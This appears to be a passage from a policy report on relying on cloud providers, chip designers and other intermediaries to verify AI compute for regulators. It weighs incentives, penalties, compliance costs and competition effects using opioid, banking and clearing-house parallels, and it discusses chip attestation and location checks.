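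Some of the failures involved underfunded monitoring rather than bribery. WTOP News' *DOJ sues pharma giant for allegedly helping to fuel the opioid epidemic* (2022) reports the government's claim that AmerisourceBergen spent more on taxis and office supplies in one year than on its monitoring system. Cardinal Health, another of the big three wholesalers, had only two of its 40,000 employees working on suspicious orders before 2007, according to court filings that Pulse Uganda's *The Giants at the Heart of the Opioid Crisis* describes. The wholesalers also set their own thresholds for reporting orders, and some were so high that few orders reached them.

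McKesson, the third of the big three, investigated a customer before reporting its orders. Fortune (2017) explains that once McKesson decided a pharmacy was suspicious, it sent the DEA a handful of that pharmacy's past orders. The company considered this more practical than reporting each order separately, but the agency could therefore learn of an order long after the pharmacy placed it.

Early penalties did little to change this. In 2008, McKesson paid $13.25 million and Cardinal $34 million over suspicious orders. Cardinal paid another $64 million in settlements between 2012 and 2017, and DEA's *McKesson Agrees To Pay Record $150 Million Settlement* (2017) announced a second, much larger penalty for McKesson. The largest costs came later, mostly in cases brought by state and local governments. KSAT's *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case* (2026) puts all opioid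 settlements with governments over the past decade at more than $50 billion, including settlements by drugmakers and pharmacies.

The regulator was partly to blame. In Anchorage Daily News' *Distributors, pharmacies and manufacturers respond to DEA data about opioid sales* (2019), AmerisourceBergen complained that it sent the DEA daily reports of its orders but never learned how the agency used them. It said the DEA began sharing limited data with wholesalers only after a 2018 law required it. A wholesaler could see only its own sales, so a pharmacy could spread its purchases among several suppliers without any of them noticing. The DEA had the combined figures, as a shared register of compute purchases would, and still failed to stop the diversion.

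A cloud provider would have fewer excuses for failing to report than an opioid wholesaler. It has only a handful of customers large enough to train a frontier model, and a threshold set as a number of computing operations is clearer than a duty to recognise a suspicious order. But opioid diversion caused overdose deaths and left shipment records, which gave prosecutors and local governments something to investigate. A hidden training run might harm nobody for years, or ever, so a provider could reasonably expect a smaller chance of discovery and fewer lawsuits.

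### Changing the incentives

Paying inspectors from a common pool removes their reason to please the company they inspect. It would help less with providers, because the pool would cover only the cost of monitoring. Even if a government paid a provider $5 million a year for monitoring, the provider would still stand to lose $41 million if it lost the contract. The payment would at least address the kind of neglect the US government alleged at AmerisourceBergen, where monitoring cost money and brought in no revenue.

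Random assignment prevents companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, but it needs a large enough group of qualified firms. If there are only three, each will audit a given provider about a third of the time, and all three may want that provider's consulting work in the years between audits. The regulator would have to exclude firms with consulting contracts, which makes the group even smaller. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in fields where it takes time to learn a client's books, as it would in a large data centre.

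Spot checks make a false report more likely to be discovered. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that oversight through compute providers depends on their cooperation, and proposes routine inspections and "challenge" inspections, which an authority demands when it suspects a violation. If such checks raised the chance of discovery from 10 to 50 per cent, the penalty needed in the simplest case would fall from $410 million to $82 million. Gujarat's engineers checked one reading in five, but a regulator could check every large training customer because there are so few. Its inspectors would need evidence that the provider doesn't control, such as the chip designer's sales records and the electricity company's meter readings.

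Employees may know about a false report long before any inspector does. Suppose each person who knows has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is about 23 per cent if five people know and 64 per cent if 20 do. A reward could raise those chances, and it would also work at companies like Google and Meta, where no outside provider can report. In practice, colleagues influence each other, and a company can limit how many people know.

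Whistleblower suits can take years to resolve, as the opioid cases show. In October 2026, the pharmacy chain CVS agreed to pay $315 million over claims that it had filled unlawful prescriptions, though it denied wrongdoing. The deal also settled a suit that a former employee had filed seven years earlier, in 2019 (Hayek 2026, *CVS To Pay $315 Million Over Claims It Filled Unlawful Opioid Prescriptions*). She sued under the False Claims Act, which lets people sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The act applied because federal health programmes had paid for many of the prescriptions. A provider that hides a training run usually takes no money from the government, so whistleblowers would need a new law, preferably one that pays out sooner.

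Fines on a company may also fail to influence the people who make its decisions. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Washington Post and 60 Minutes question McKesson's 2017 $150-million fine* relays claims by DEA investigators that they had enough evidence for a criminal case against McKesson but that the agency's lawyers preferred to settle. McKesson denied any criminal behaviour. In 2019, prosecutors criminally charged a smaller wholesaler, Rochester Drug Co-Operative, and two of its former executives, and a jury convicted its former chief executive in 2022. An executive who might go to prison can't treat the penalty as a business expense. But if the reporting duty is vague, the threat of prison may lead providers to report every large customer and bury the regulator in useless reports.

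Heim and colleagues suggested rules to keep providers and developers sufficiently independent when they form partnerships. They also considered using competition law to limit the closest partnerships. Such limits would directly address the largest incentive in the table, but they would also mean unwinding investments worth many billions of dollars, which is a lot to ask for the sake of more reliable reports. A less disruptive rule would bar a provider from being the only source of information about a developer in which it has a stake.

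### Revoking a licence the market depends on

Losing its licence should be the penalty an intermediary fears most, but the regulator has to be willing to impose it. In 2019, a judge recommended that the DEA revoke Morris & Dickson's registrations. Goodman and Mustian found that the agency took nearly four years to do so, while the company kept shipping opioids. Former officials told them that such decisions usually take no more than two years. The DEA blamed the delay partly on the company, saying it had sought postponements during the pandemic and pursued a settlement.

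The revocation never took effect. According to the law firm Quarles' *It's (Apparently) Never Too Late Part II*, an appeals court suspended the revocation while the company challenged it, and the two sides settled in January 2024. The DEA announced the next month that Morris & Dickson had admitted wrongdoing, given up one of its two registrations, forfeited $19 million and accepted five years of additional reporting. The $19 million was less than half a per cent of the company's annual revenue of about $4 billion.

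Three much larger wholesalers could probably have served most of the company's customers, so this was not simply a case of a company too important to close. The company had also spent heavily on improving its controls, which made revocation look harsh by 2023. But the DEA had few milder options because, according to Mondaq's *DEA reaches $19 million administrative settlement for Controlled Substances Act violations*, it can't impose fines in its own proceedings.

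Louis Milione, a former head of the DEA division that oversees such drugs, was the consultant who helped the company improve those controls. He returned to the DEA in 2021 as its second-in-command. The agency said he took no part in the case, and PBS's *DEA reverses decision stripping drug distributor of licenses for fueling opioid crisis* reports that he later went back to the consulting firm. Few people understand AI data centres well enough to regulate them, so a compute regulator and the companies it licenses would probably hire from the same small group.

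A large cloud provider would be much harder to replace than Morris & Dickson. Suppose *k* providers are the same size, and each has a share *s* of its chips idle. If one loses its licence, the others can take on all its customers only if

*k* ≥ 1/*s*

This requires at least 10 providers if 10 per cent of chips are idle, and at least 20 if 5 per cent are. The five largest owners of AI chips each hold an average of about 14 per cent of the world's computing power. In a market of seven companies that size, about 14 per cent of all chips would have to be idle, which is unlikely because chips are expensive and in high demand. Having fewer providers makes inspection easier but makes each provider harder to shut down. The problem is worst at the foundry stage, where no competitor could replace TSMC.

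Providers can work this out too. Suppose a licence is worth $5 billion in future profits and the chance of discovery is 10 per cent. If discovery always led to revocation, the expected loss would be $500 million, far more than the $41 million at stake in the contract. But if the provider thinks the regulator would revoke the licence after only one discovery in 50, the expected loss falls to $10 million, and the provider expects to gain by staying silent.

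Smaller penalties that the regulator would actually use may therefore deter more. It could license each data centre separately and close one at a time, much as Morris & Dickson lost one of its two registrations. It could ban a provider from accepting new large customers, or withhold the next generation of chips. For a serious offence, a court could put an outside manager in charge of the data centre, so that customers kept their service while the owner lost control and profits. This would need new legislation, and it would work only for data centres inside the country. The United States would still have to rely mainly on withholding chips to penalise a provider abroad.

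## Who gains and who loses access to compute

A provider that could lose its licence or its chip supply over one bad customer has a reason to turn away legitimate ones. Checking customers also costs money, takes time and gives some companies information about others. A licensed channel can therefore change who gets computing power even if every intermediary is honest. The November 2026 rule is so new that the evidence on its effects is mostly analysts' forecasts and operators' comments to reporters.

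### The fixed cost of compliance

Whether it has 800 chips or 100,000, a data centre needs someone to check customers, keep records and answer exporters' questions. Suppose this work costs $500,000 a year, an H100 rents for $2 an hour all year, and a quarter of the rent is profit.

| Chips | Annual revenue | Profit before compliance | Share of profit spent on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 758 | $13.3 million | $3.3 million | 15% |
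| 100,000 | $1.75 billion | $438 million | 0.1% |

A larger operator would probably need more staff, but not 130 times as many.

Official estimates of the burden are much lower. For the 2025 foundry rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected 375 more licence applications a year, at about half an hour each, and 1,704 other submissions taking 385 hours in total, or less than 14 minutes each. These figures seem to cover the time to fill in and send forms. They can't include much legal advice, investigation of a customer's owners or lost business while an application is pending. BIS did not analyse the effect on small firms because export rules are exempt from the requirement to do so.

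Chipmakers complained about costs that fall especially on young companies. Several designers often share one silicon wafer to save money on early samples. The Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS that the rule imposed a substantial burden on every submission for a shared wafer, though a batch typically yields only a few hundred dies per design. If BIS would not exempt these wafers completely, the association suggested exempting up to 600 dies or 10 wafers per customer in each batch. That would help start-ups, but BIS would also need an annual limit. Otherwise a front company could order 600 dies every month and collect 7,200 in a year.

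### Customers who cost too much to check

An operator that cares only about profit will accept a customer if

*m* × *R* > *c* + *r* × *L*

where *R* is what the customer pays, *m* is the profit margin, *c* is the cost of checking the customer, *r* is the chance that it turns out to be a forbidden one, and *L* is what the operator would then lose.

A small customer can fail this test just because checking it costs too much. A company that rents eight H100s for a month pays about $11,700, of which $2,900 is the operator's profit, so a $3,000 investigation of the company's owners would wipe out that profit. The operator can't skip the check for small customers, because the exporter's questions about ownership cover them too. An automated search of company registers would be much cheaper, but it works badly for customers from countries whose registers are secret or incomplete.

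For a large customer, the operator's risk of being cut off from new chips matters more than the cost of the check. Renting 800 H100s to a company for a year earns the operator about $3.5 million in profit, which easily covers a $50,000 report. But if being cut off would cost the operator $300 million, it should refuse any such customer that it thinks is more than about 1.2 per cent likely to have a hidden Chinese owner. An honest start-up with an investor in Hong Kong might not be able to convince the operator that its risk is below that level.

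Banks call this de-risking. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, studied it in *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018) by surveying banks, including those near the Mexican border. An estimated 80 per cent of the border banks had closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to money-laundering risk. An estimated 80 per cent had also limited or refused accounts for high-risk types of customer because those customers attracted closer official scrutiny. Both figures have a margin of error of 11 percentage points.

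The second figure is better evidence of de-risking, because some of the closed accounts probably belonged to criminals. Both figures count banks rather than customers, so a bank that closed one account counts the same as one that closed a thousand. The US Treasury's *De-Risking Strategy* (2023) concluded that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions to drop customers, though it relied largely on consultations.

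Banks have also withdrawn from whole countries. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice, von Peter and Boar, 2020) uses records from the payment network Swift to count correspondent banks, which handle cross-border payments for other banks. The number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments grew. Countries with weak governance and poor controls on money laundering tended to lose more. Low profits and bank mergers may explain part of the decline.

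The comparison with compute is weakest for the largest customers. A bank may earn a few hundred dollars a year from a small money-transfer business, but a cloud provider can earn millions from a single AI developer and can afford to investigate it properly. There are also far fewer such developers. The comparison works better for small customers and for those from countries that BIS considers risky, because a provider may find it easier to refuse them all than to work out which are safe.

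### The validated end-user tiers of 2025

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have made government approval of individual companies central to the worldwide trade in AI chips. It divided countries into three tiers, and Holland & Knight's *New Export Controls Could Affect Israeli AI Industry* (2025) counted Israel and 150 others in the second. Each of these countries faced a cap equivalent to about 50,000 H100s through 2027, but data-centre companies could escape it by becoming validated end users, for which the rule offered two kinds of status:

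- **Universal status** was for companies based in the United States or one of 18 close allies. A single approval would have let a company equip data centres in most of the world. It had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in the United States and those allies, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one other country. American companies also had to keep at least half at home.
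- **National status** was open to companies from most other countries too, but each approval covered only one country. It allowed a company to buy the equivalent of about 320,000 advanced chips over two years.

The percentage caps in the universal tier favoured big companies. A cloud company with a million chips could have put 70,000 in Malaysia, while one with 10,000 could have put only 700. National status gave local companies a way to compete, though they would have had to meet demanding security standards. Some of these standards were not due to apply until January 2026, according to JD Supra (2025).

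BIS never enforced the rule. According to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule two days before companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. National Law Review notes that an older, general validated end-user programme survives. The tiers never operated, so nobody knows how many local companies would have obtained approval or how long they would have waited.

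### The advantage of American ownership

The November 2026 rule gave American companies a simpler advantage by exempting them from the new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The table shows how this applies to 1,000 H100s.

| Who wants to use the chips | What the November rule requires |
|---|---|
| An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia and no Chinese customers | No licence, but the supplier reports the shipment to BIS |
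| A Malaysian cloud company with the same kind of data centre | A licence before the chips arrive |
| A Malaysian start-up that rents from the American company | Nothing from the start-up except answers to the provider's checks |
| A Chinese company that rents from either provider | A licence for the provider or its chip supplier |
| A Chinese company that rents in Texas | No licence |

The Malaysian cloud company may eventually get its licence, but the wait could cost it revenue and customers. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, expects new projects with Chinese links to face "delays of months", according to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*. He added that lenders hold back when an operator can't tell them when its chips will arrive. At $2 per chip-hour, an operator planning 5,000 H100s would lose about $21.6 million in revenue for every three months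 of delay. Customers who need compute sooner could go to its American competitor.

That gives the American company bargaining power and may also help it get space and electricity. Digital Realty, an American operator that rents out data-centre space, has 50 megawatts to fill in Singapore and more applicants than it can accept. Its regional head said in The Business Times' *Chilling effect* that the company will have to be more selective and may prefer tenants that can import chips easily. The brokerage CGS International expects the rule to benefit the largest American cloud companies. However, an analyst at Macquarie predicted a "slowdown, not a halt", and Keppel, a Singaporean operator with a similar allocation, does not expect a significant impact.

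Malaysia has the most at stake. *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country attracted RM123.5 billion of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. By June, data centres there had signed agreements for 8.4 gigawatts of electricity. The Business Times reports that about 30 per cent of this was linked to American companies, and analysts could not clearly identify the users of the rest. Some of those projects presumably depended on Chinese customers, whose demand BIS wants to restrict, so the loss of a project is not always unintended. But a Malaysian university or telephone company that wants its own chips also needs a licence, even if it has no Chinese customers.

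Governments can negotiate better terms. In November, the Commerce Department approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar. Up to 200,000 will go to data centres owned by American companies and the rest to QAI, a state-owned company, according to WSJ's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). In 2025, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates received permission for up to 35,000 each. A private company in Qatar outside such a deal may find it easier to rent chips from one of the chosen companies than to obtain its own.

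### Chip designers outside the favoured countries

The rules can treat buyers and designers from the same country very differently, as in Israel. Nvidia said in late November that its partners plan to use more than 200,000 of its newest chips in Israel by 2030, so the country has access to plenty of foreign hardware. But an Israeli start-up that designs its own AI chip may be unable to get it made.

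If two start-ups with identical AI chips, one in Munich and one in Tel Aviv, both apply to join BIS's approved list on 31 December 2026, the Munich firm can keep its authorised status for 180 days while it waits. Israeli firms can't have that status, so the Tel Aviv firm's foundry needs a licence for every shipment until BIS approves the firm. If the firms pose the same risk, the difference in treatment depends only on where they have their headquarters. BIS uses country groups because their members cooperate on export controls, which helps predict the average risk of firms in those countries but is little help in judging a particular firm.

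The rule has also disrupted orders for more ordinary chips. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC is halting some work on chips made with 16-nanometre or more advanced processes unless customers get US licences. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, citing Nikkei Asia, says that the held shipments include some for designers outside China and that the rule affects chips for phones and cars. Nikkei's source expected the delays to hurt many start-ups in Asia. The pauses could be brief, lasting only while TSMC reviews its customers, but a start-up with one product and a few months of cash is less able to wait than Apple, which is on the approved list.

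An approved packaging firm also gains when a competitor is left off the list. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned in 2025 that if an American packager's foreign subsidiary could not obtain approved status, foreign packagers would take the subsidiary's work. The association was defending its members, but a list can still shift business to a foreign competitor without making the chips safer.

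### Who owns and hosts the computing power

The largest companies were already increasing their share of AI computing power before the November rule, and by the end of 2025 the five biggest owners of AI chips held 71 per cent of the world total. In the overall cloud market, Synergy Research Group put Amazon's worldwide share at 29 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft's at 20 per cent and Google's at 13 per cent. Smaller AI cloud companies could still do business, though many of them rented chips to the largest companies.

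The hardware is also concentrated geographically. In 2025, researchers at the University of Oxford counted only 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI. In Epoch AI's dataset of AI supercomputers, the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power and China about 15 per cent in May 2025, but the dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. The five countries that now need licences have about 5.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, or 7 to 9 per cent of the world's, according to the Singaporean bank DBS, cited in The Business Times. These figures include ordinary data centres with no AI chips.

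These figures suggest that most countries depend on computing power in other countries, so a developer in Nairobi could have few alternatives if a handful of American companies refused them. They also mean that an exemption for American companies mostly helps firms that were already ahead. None of the figures measures the effect of licensing.

### Seeing rivals' orders and plans

Relying on private firms for verification gives some of them information about their competitors. A data centre operator may have to show an exporter who its customers are and how many chips they use. Nvidia, which invests in some AI companies, could then learn how quickly their rivals are expanding. A packaging company that attests to a chip's transistor count has to see the planned design of the package. Intel makes and packages chips for other companies while also selling its own, so it could see a competitor's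 design.

Cloud providers have the most direct conflict of interest. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop AI models and also rent computing power to other developers. A provider can already tell from its billing records when a rival has reserved, say, 40,000 chips for three months. Customer checks could also reveal the purpose of the work, the client and the training start date. If the provider learned that a rival was about to start a large run, it could release its own model sooner or raise the price of additional chips.

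There is little public evidence that providers misuse information in this way, and they have a strong commercial reason not to, since customers would leave. That reason is weaker when chips are scarce or when a developer has already built its software around one provider. A developer may therefore prefer to build its own data centre. Only the richest developers can afford to do this, and it removes the independent provider that the regulator was relying on.

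### Does a high threshold protect small firms?

Heim and colleagues expected their scheme for cloud providers to have limited effects on competition because it would cover only customers working at the scale of the largest AI models. Their argument is convincing at that scale, because even a very thorough check would add less than 0.1% to the $164 million cost of a training run of 10^26 operations.

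The trigger in the November rule is about 50 times lower. Renting 758 H100s for 90 days costs about $3.3 million, which a well-funded start-up or a university consortium might spend. A $50,000 check would still add only 1.5 per cent to that cost, so customers above the trigger can probably afford it.

The trigger protects smaller customers much less than one would expect from the figure of 758. An operator has to check all its customers to show that the restricted ones together stay below 12 million TPP. The licence requirement for the five countries has no minimum order size, so a Thai hospital that wants eight H100s of its own would normally need a licence. A foundry has to establish the status of a small prototype chip as well as a large commercial one. Heim and colleagues' defence therefore works for their own proposal but only partly for the rules BIS has adopted.

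Another argument for intermediaries is that they do work small firms would otherwise have to do themselves. BIS made this argument for the quarterly foundry reports, which a few large manufacturers file on behalf of many designers. The Malaysian start-up in the earlier example benefits similarly, because its American cloud provider has already dealt with the import rules. Hendrichs told CNA that companies renting from American clouds would be less affected than those that want to own chips.

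This is a real saving, but a small firm that rents compute depends on its provider and has to accept its prices and terms, whereas one that owned its chips would not. The saving also goes only to firms the intermediary accepts. A firm it rejects would benefit more from direct access to the regulator than from a cheaper form.

### Protecting applicants and customers

The approved lists for chip designers and packaging firms have published admission criteria, but the process is harder on applicants than on firms already listed. The Bureau of Industry and Security handles applications under *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*. The review committee, made up of the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and sometimes other agencies, must agree unanimously to admit a company but can remove one by majority vote. If each of the four departments independently had a 90 per cent chance of supporting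 an application, it would succeed about 66 per cent of the time (0.9^4).

Requiring unanimity makes sense if admitting the wrong company could let thousands of AI chips reach the Chinese military. But it also lets one department block a company over a concern that the others consider trivial. The committee could require that department to give written reasons, summarising secret intelligence where necessary, so that the applicant can correct mistakes.

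The procedure allows 30 days for a decision, counted from when all the agencies have the complete application and paused whenever the committee is waiting for more information. If the committee asks three questions and the company takes three weeks to answer each, a decision could take 93 days. Temporary status protects a designer in Munich during that time. Extending it to any applicant that passes a basic ownership check would help the Tel Aviv firm, but could let a well-disguised front company order chips for a few months. BIS could reduce that risk by capping the number of chips.

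An agency that disagrees with the committee can take the case to a higher government body, but the procedure describes no such route for the applicant. BIS said in 2025 that a refusal would not trigger a new licence requirement or prevent a company from applying again. That reassurance is less useful now, because the November rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips from any designer that is neither approved nor authorised. Letting applicants appeal to an official outside the committee would be a modest addition. Customers of cloud providers need an appeal too, because a provider that turns a customer away doesn't normally have to explain its decision to anyone.

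A duty to serve would go further by requiring providers to accept every customer that passes the checks. EU law similarly gives consumers a right to a basic payment account. A duty for compute providers would have to let them refuse customers they suspect, or they would no longer be useful as a check. It would also have to exempt providers with no spare chips. A dishonest or overcautious provider could use either exception as an excuse, so the regulator would need to compare refusal rates across providers and investigate the outliers.

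Reusable checks might help more customers at a lower cost. If an accredited firm investigated a customer once for $50,000 and five providers accepted the result, the cost would be $10,000 per provider. Providers would worry about being punished for the firm's mistakes, so the regulator would have to promise not to penalise a provider that relied on the result in good faith. A careless investigation could still mislead all five providers.

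The same accredited firm could keep competitors from seeing each other's plans. It would hold customers' names and ownership records and tell the exporter only that the data centre had done its checks and that restricted companies were using, say, 6.3 million TPP. BIS has not said whether it would accept such a summary. A similar separation within a cloud company would keep the compliance team's files away from the people who sell computing power or develop models. Amazon made a comparable promise to the European Commission in 2022, agreeing not to use other sellers' non-public data for its own retail business, and an outside trustee monitors its compliance. A cloud provider's customers would need the same kind of monitoring because they cannot see which of its employees have opened their files.

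## Whether the channel reduces the need for trust or moves it

A regulator that doubts what AI developers say about their training runs may have just as much reason to doubt a cloud provider. The objection goes as follows:

1. The regulator cannot verify what developers tell it.
2. It therefore relies on intermediaries to check developers.
3. It cannot verify what intermediaries tell it either.
4. So it has the same doubt as before, about fewer companies.

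Regulators mostly have to take developers' reports on trust, because SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both depend on the developer's own account. Intermediaries seem easier to verify. An inspector can't confirm everything a provider reports, but can count its chips and compare the total with its electricity bill. Relying on fewer companies also helps if the regulator can then inspect a larger share of them, as in the earlier inspection model.

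How far the channel reduces the need for trust depends largely on whether the regulator replaces the developer's report with the provider's or compares the two. Suppose developers misreport 20 per cent of large training runs and providers misreport 10 per cent. A regulator that switches from developers' reports to providers' reports halves its errors, but it still can't tell which reports are wrong. If it collects both and investigates every mismatch, a run stays hidden only when both reports are false. If the two companies' false reports are unrelated, that happens for 2 per cent of runs. If providers misreport only runs that the developer also misreports, it happens for 10 per cent, and the regulator gains nothing by asking the developer as well.

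BIS's list of approved chip designers does less to reduce the need for trust. Vetting gives BIS more reason to believe Nvidia than an unknown start-up, but foundries still rely on what the designer tells them.

### When an intermediary needs less trust than a developer

Defenders of the channel can reply that an intermediary needs less trust if it is easier to inspect, has more to lose, has different interests from the developer, or keeps records that others can check. Real intermediaries vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

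Some things about cloud providers are fairly easy to inspect, because their chips stay in known buildings and their billing records show who used them. Inspectors have more trouble finding out who ultimately owns a customer or what the customer is training. Prosecutors also allege that smugglers used dummy servers to fool inspectors.

A small data-centre operator that needs Nvidia's next shipment has a lot to lose from a false report. The threat of losing a licence is weaker for the companies that host the largest training runs, since a regulator would hesitate to revoke theirs.

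Intermediaries' interests are also least likely to differ from developers' where the difference would help most. An electricity company gains nothing by hiding a training run, but the largest cloud companies own stakes in developers they supply. A regulator can't assign cloud providers to developers at random, the way Gujarat assigns its auditors.

Records that others can check are the most useful, because the regulator doesn't have to judge the provider's character. Suppose an operator owns 30,000 H100s but reports only 20,000 to hide a run on the other 10,000. The exporter's records show 30,000 deliveries. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site draws about 39 megawatts when all its chips are busy, but the reported chips would account for only 26. To keep the run secret, the operator has to falsify two other companies' records or explain both gaps.

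### What happened when banks began using clearing houses

Derivatives markets have already tried replacing trust in many firms with trust in one. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults, and each party risks the other not paying. A clearing house, also called a central counterparty, becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so a bank relies on the clearing house for payment instead of on each trading partner. After the 2008 financial crisis, many governments made banks use clearing houses for standard derivatives.

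Duffie and Zhu (2011), in *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?*, found that moving one class of contracts to a clearing house can, in plausible cases, increase average exposure. This is because it disrupts netting, or setting one debt against another. If bank A owes bank B $100 million on interest-rate contracts and B owes A $80 million on credit contracts, B stands to lose only $20 million if A fails. If a clearing house takes over the credit contracts, B can no longer set that $80 million against A's debt, so it could lose the full $100 million. The clearing house can, however, net A's credit contracts across all the other banks. The change reduces average exposure only if this new netting offsets more than the netting it replaces.

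In their basic model, the amount that two dealers owe each other on each class of contract is random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *s*. The amounts are independent. With *N* dealers and *K* classes of contract, a dealer's expected exposure without a clearing house, ignoring collateral, is

0.399 × *s* × (*N* − 1) × √*K*

and if a clearing house takes over one class it is

0.399 × *s* × [(*N* − 1) × √(*K* − 1) + √(*N* − 1)]

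The last term is the exposure to the clearing house itself. With 10 dealers, four classes and a standard deviation of $100 million, the results are:

| Arrangement | Expected exposure per dealer |
|---|---|
| No clearing house | $718 million |
| A clearing house for one of the four classes | $742 million |
| Four clearing houses, one for each class | $479 million |
| One clearing house for all four classes | $239 million |

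Clearing a single class slightly increases exposure here, and with four classes it would reduce exposure only if there were at least 15 dealers. Duffie and Zhu also showed that using separate clearing houses always leaves more exposure than putting the same contracts through one. A later paper, *Does central clearing reduce counterparty risk in realistic financial networks?*, extended the model to other patterns of trading and found that clearing can raise both the average exposure and its variability when a few dealers trade many classes of contract. In some intermediate cases, the average rises but the variability falls.

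For compute, the nearest equivalent of netting is comparing different records about the same customer. A cloud provider can currently see a customer's identity, payments, chips and network traffic together, and might notice that a small furniture importer is renting 5,000 H100s. If an accredited firm took over the identity checks to keep customers' names from competitors, the provider would see only the usage and the firm only the ownership, so both might miss the mismatch. The firm could make up for this by serving many providers and linking a customer's accounts across them. A register that covers only one country's providers could not link accounts across borders, just as a separate clearing house for each class cannot net across classes.

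The comparison with clearing houses also has limits. A clearing house collects collateral from its members and has its own capital to cover losses, while a cloud provider that misses a hidden training run does not compensate anyone. A clearing house can also cancel opposite debts against each other, which an intermediary can't do with false reports. Clearing houses became so important that governments had to supervise them closely, and any large compute intermediary would create the same need for supervision.

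### Measurements signed by the chip

One way to rely less on a provider's records is to have the chips produce their own. A modern AI chip can contain a secret key that it uses to sign statements about itself. If the provider changes a number in a signed statement before passing it on, the signature no longer matches.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already uses such signatures. Nvidia first presented it as an optional service that customers install to monitor their chips' power use, temperature and errors. According to Nvidia's technical description, a program on each server collects measurements of the chip's configuration, which the chip signs using certificates that trace back to Nvidia. The program sends the signed measurements to an Nvidia service, which compares them with the values Nvidia expects and returns a pass or a fail. The service can repeat the check daily.

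The provider can't easily fake a pass, but everyone has to trust Nvidia. The company designs the chip, issues its certificates, publishes the expected values and runs the service that checks chips against them. Customers can run Intel's verifier on their own machines, but it still gets the expected values and certificate status from Nvidia. Nvidia also sold the chips, and it has an interest in the result. In October 2026, it told MIT Technology Review that known diversion was "insignificant" (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear*, 2026). An independent laboratory or a government could run the verifier instead, but it would still depend on Nvidia's design.

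A pass also shows only that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its low-level software. It doesn't show how many operations went into a training run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that could report this securely without revealing the developer's data or code. If each of a provider's 38,000 H100s signed a count of the operations it performed for a customer, the regulator could add up the counts and compare the total with the provider's report. But if the provider left out 5,000 chips, the other 33,000 signatures would still be valid, so the regulator would also need a complete list of the provider's chips.

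O'Gara and colleagues say protection against physical tampering is essential and call for more research on it, because a government or a rich company could open a chip and try to extract its key. They also warn that careless designs could leak trade secrets or make it easier for governments to spy on legitimate users.

Software can already verify the identity of some chips, but signed reports of whole training runs are not ready. The Fleet Intelligence software can verify Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but only monitors the older H100 and H200. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI chips to use the software, so that they can prove their chips' identity and location in BIS audits. Nvidia said the software covered more than 100,000 chips. Even if they were all B300s, they would have only about 2 per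 cent of the computing power Epoch AI estimated for the world in 2025.

Cloud companies may readily accept Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool if it gets them chips sooner. For *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed an executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia. The executive worried about the extra compliance for honest customers, but said his company would promise to use the tool if that helped it get approval.

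### Finding out where a chip is

A signed reply can also help establish a chip's location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted "landmark" server sends a signal to the chip, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server measures how long this takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so

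greatest possible distance = 300 km × (delay in milliseconds ÷ 2)

If a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 4 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away. It could be in Johor, just across the Malaysian border, but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

An owner can make the reply slower, but not faster than light allows. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip's key is nearby, but a slow one proves little, since the network may just be congested. The regulator has to trust that nobody has copied the key into another device, and that the landmark server is where it should be. The regulator also needs servers close to the data centres. Hanoi is only about 330 kilometres from the Chinese city of Nanning, so a reply within 4 milliseconds could come from either city.

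Location verification is cheap enough to try widely. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software version would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer reports a successful demonstration with H100s. But IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* says the method reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and suggests using it as a first filter and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. A chip that never connects can still raise an alarm if a registry shows where it should be.

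The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location tools can be brittle and that nobody has tested them at scale. It compares mandatory chip-security features to the Clipper chip, a failed US attempt in the 1990s to give investigators access to encrypted phone calls. Its warning about spoofing is strongest for chips that report their own position. Checks that measure delays are harder to fool, but the concern about scale is fair, since a demonstration doesn't show how often a check would wrongly fail chips if it were run on millions of them.

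Like a chip registry, location checks don't help against rentals, because the rented chips stay where they are supposed to be.
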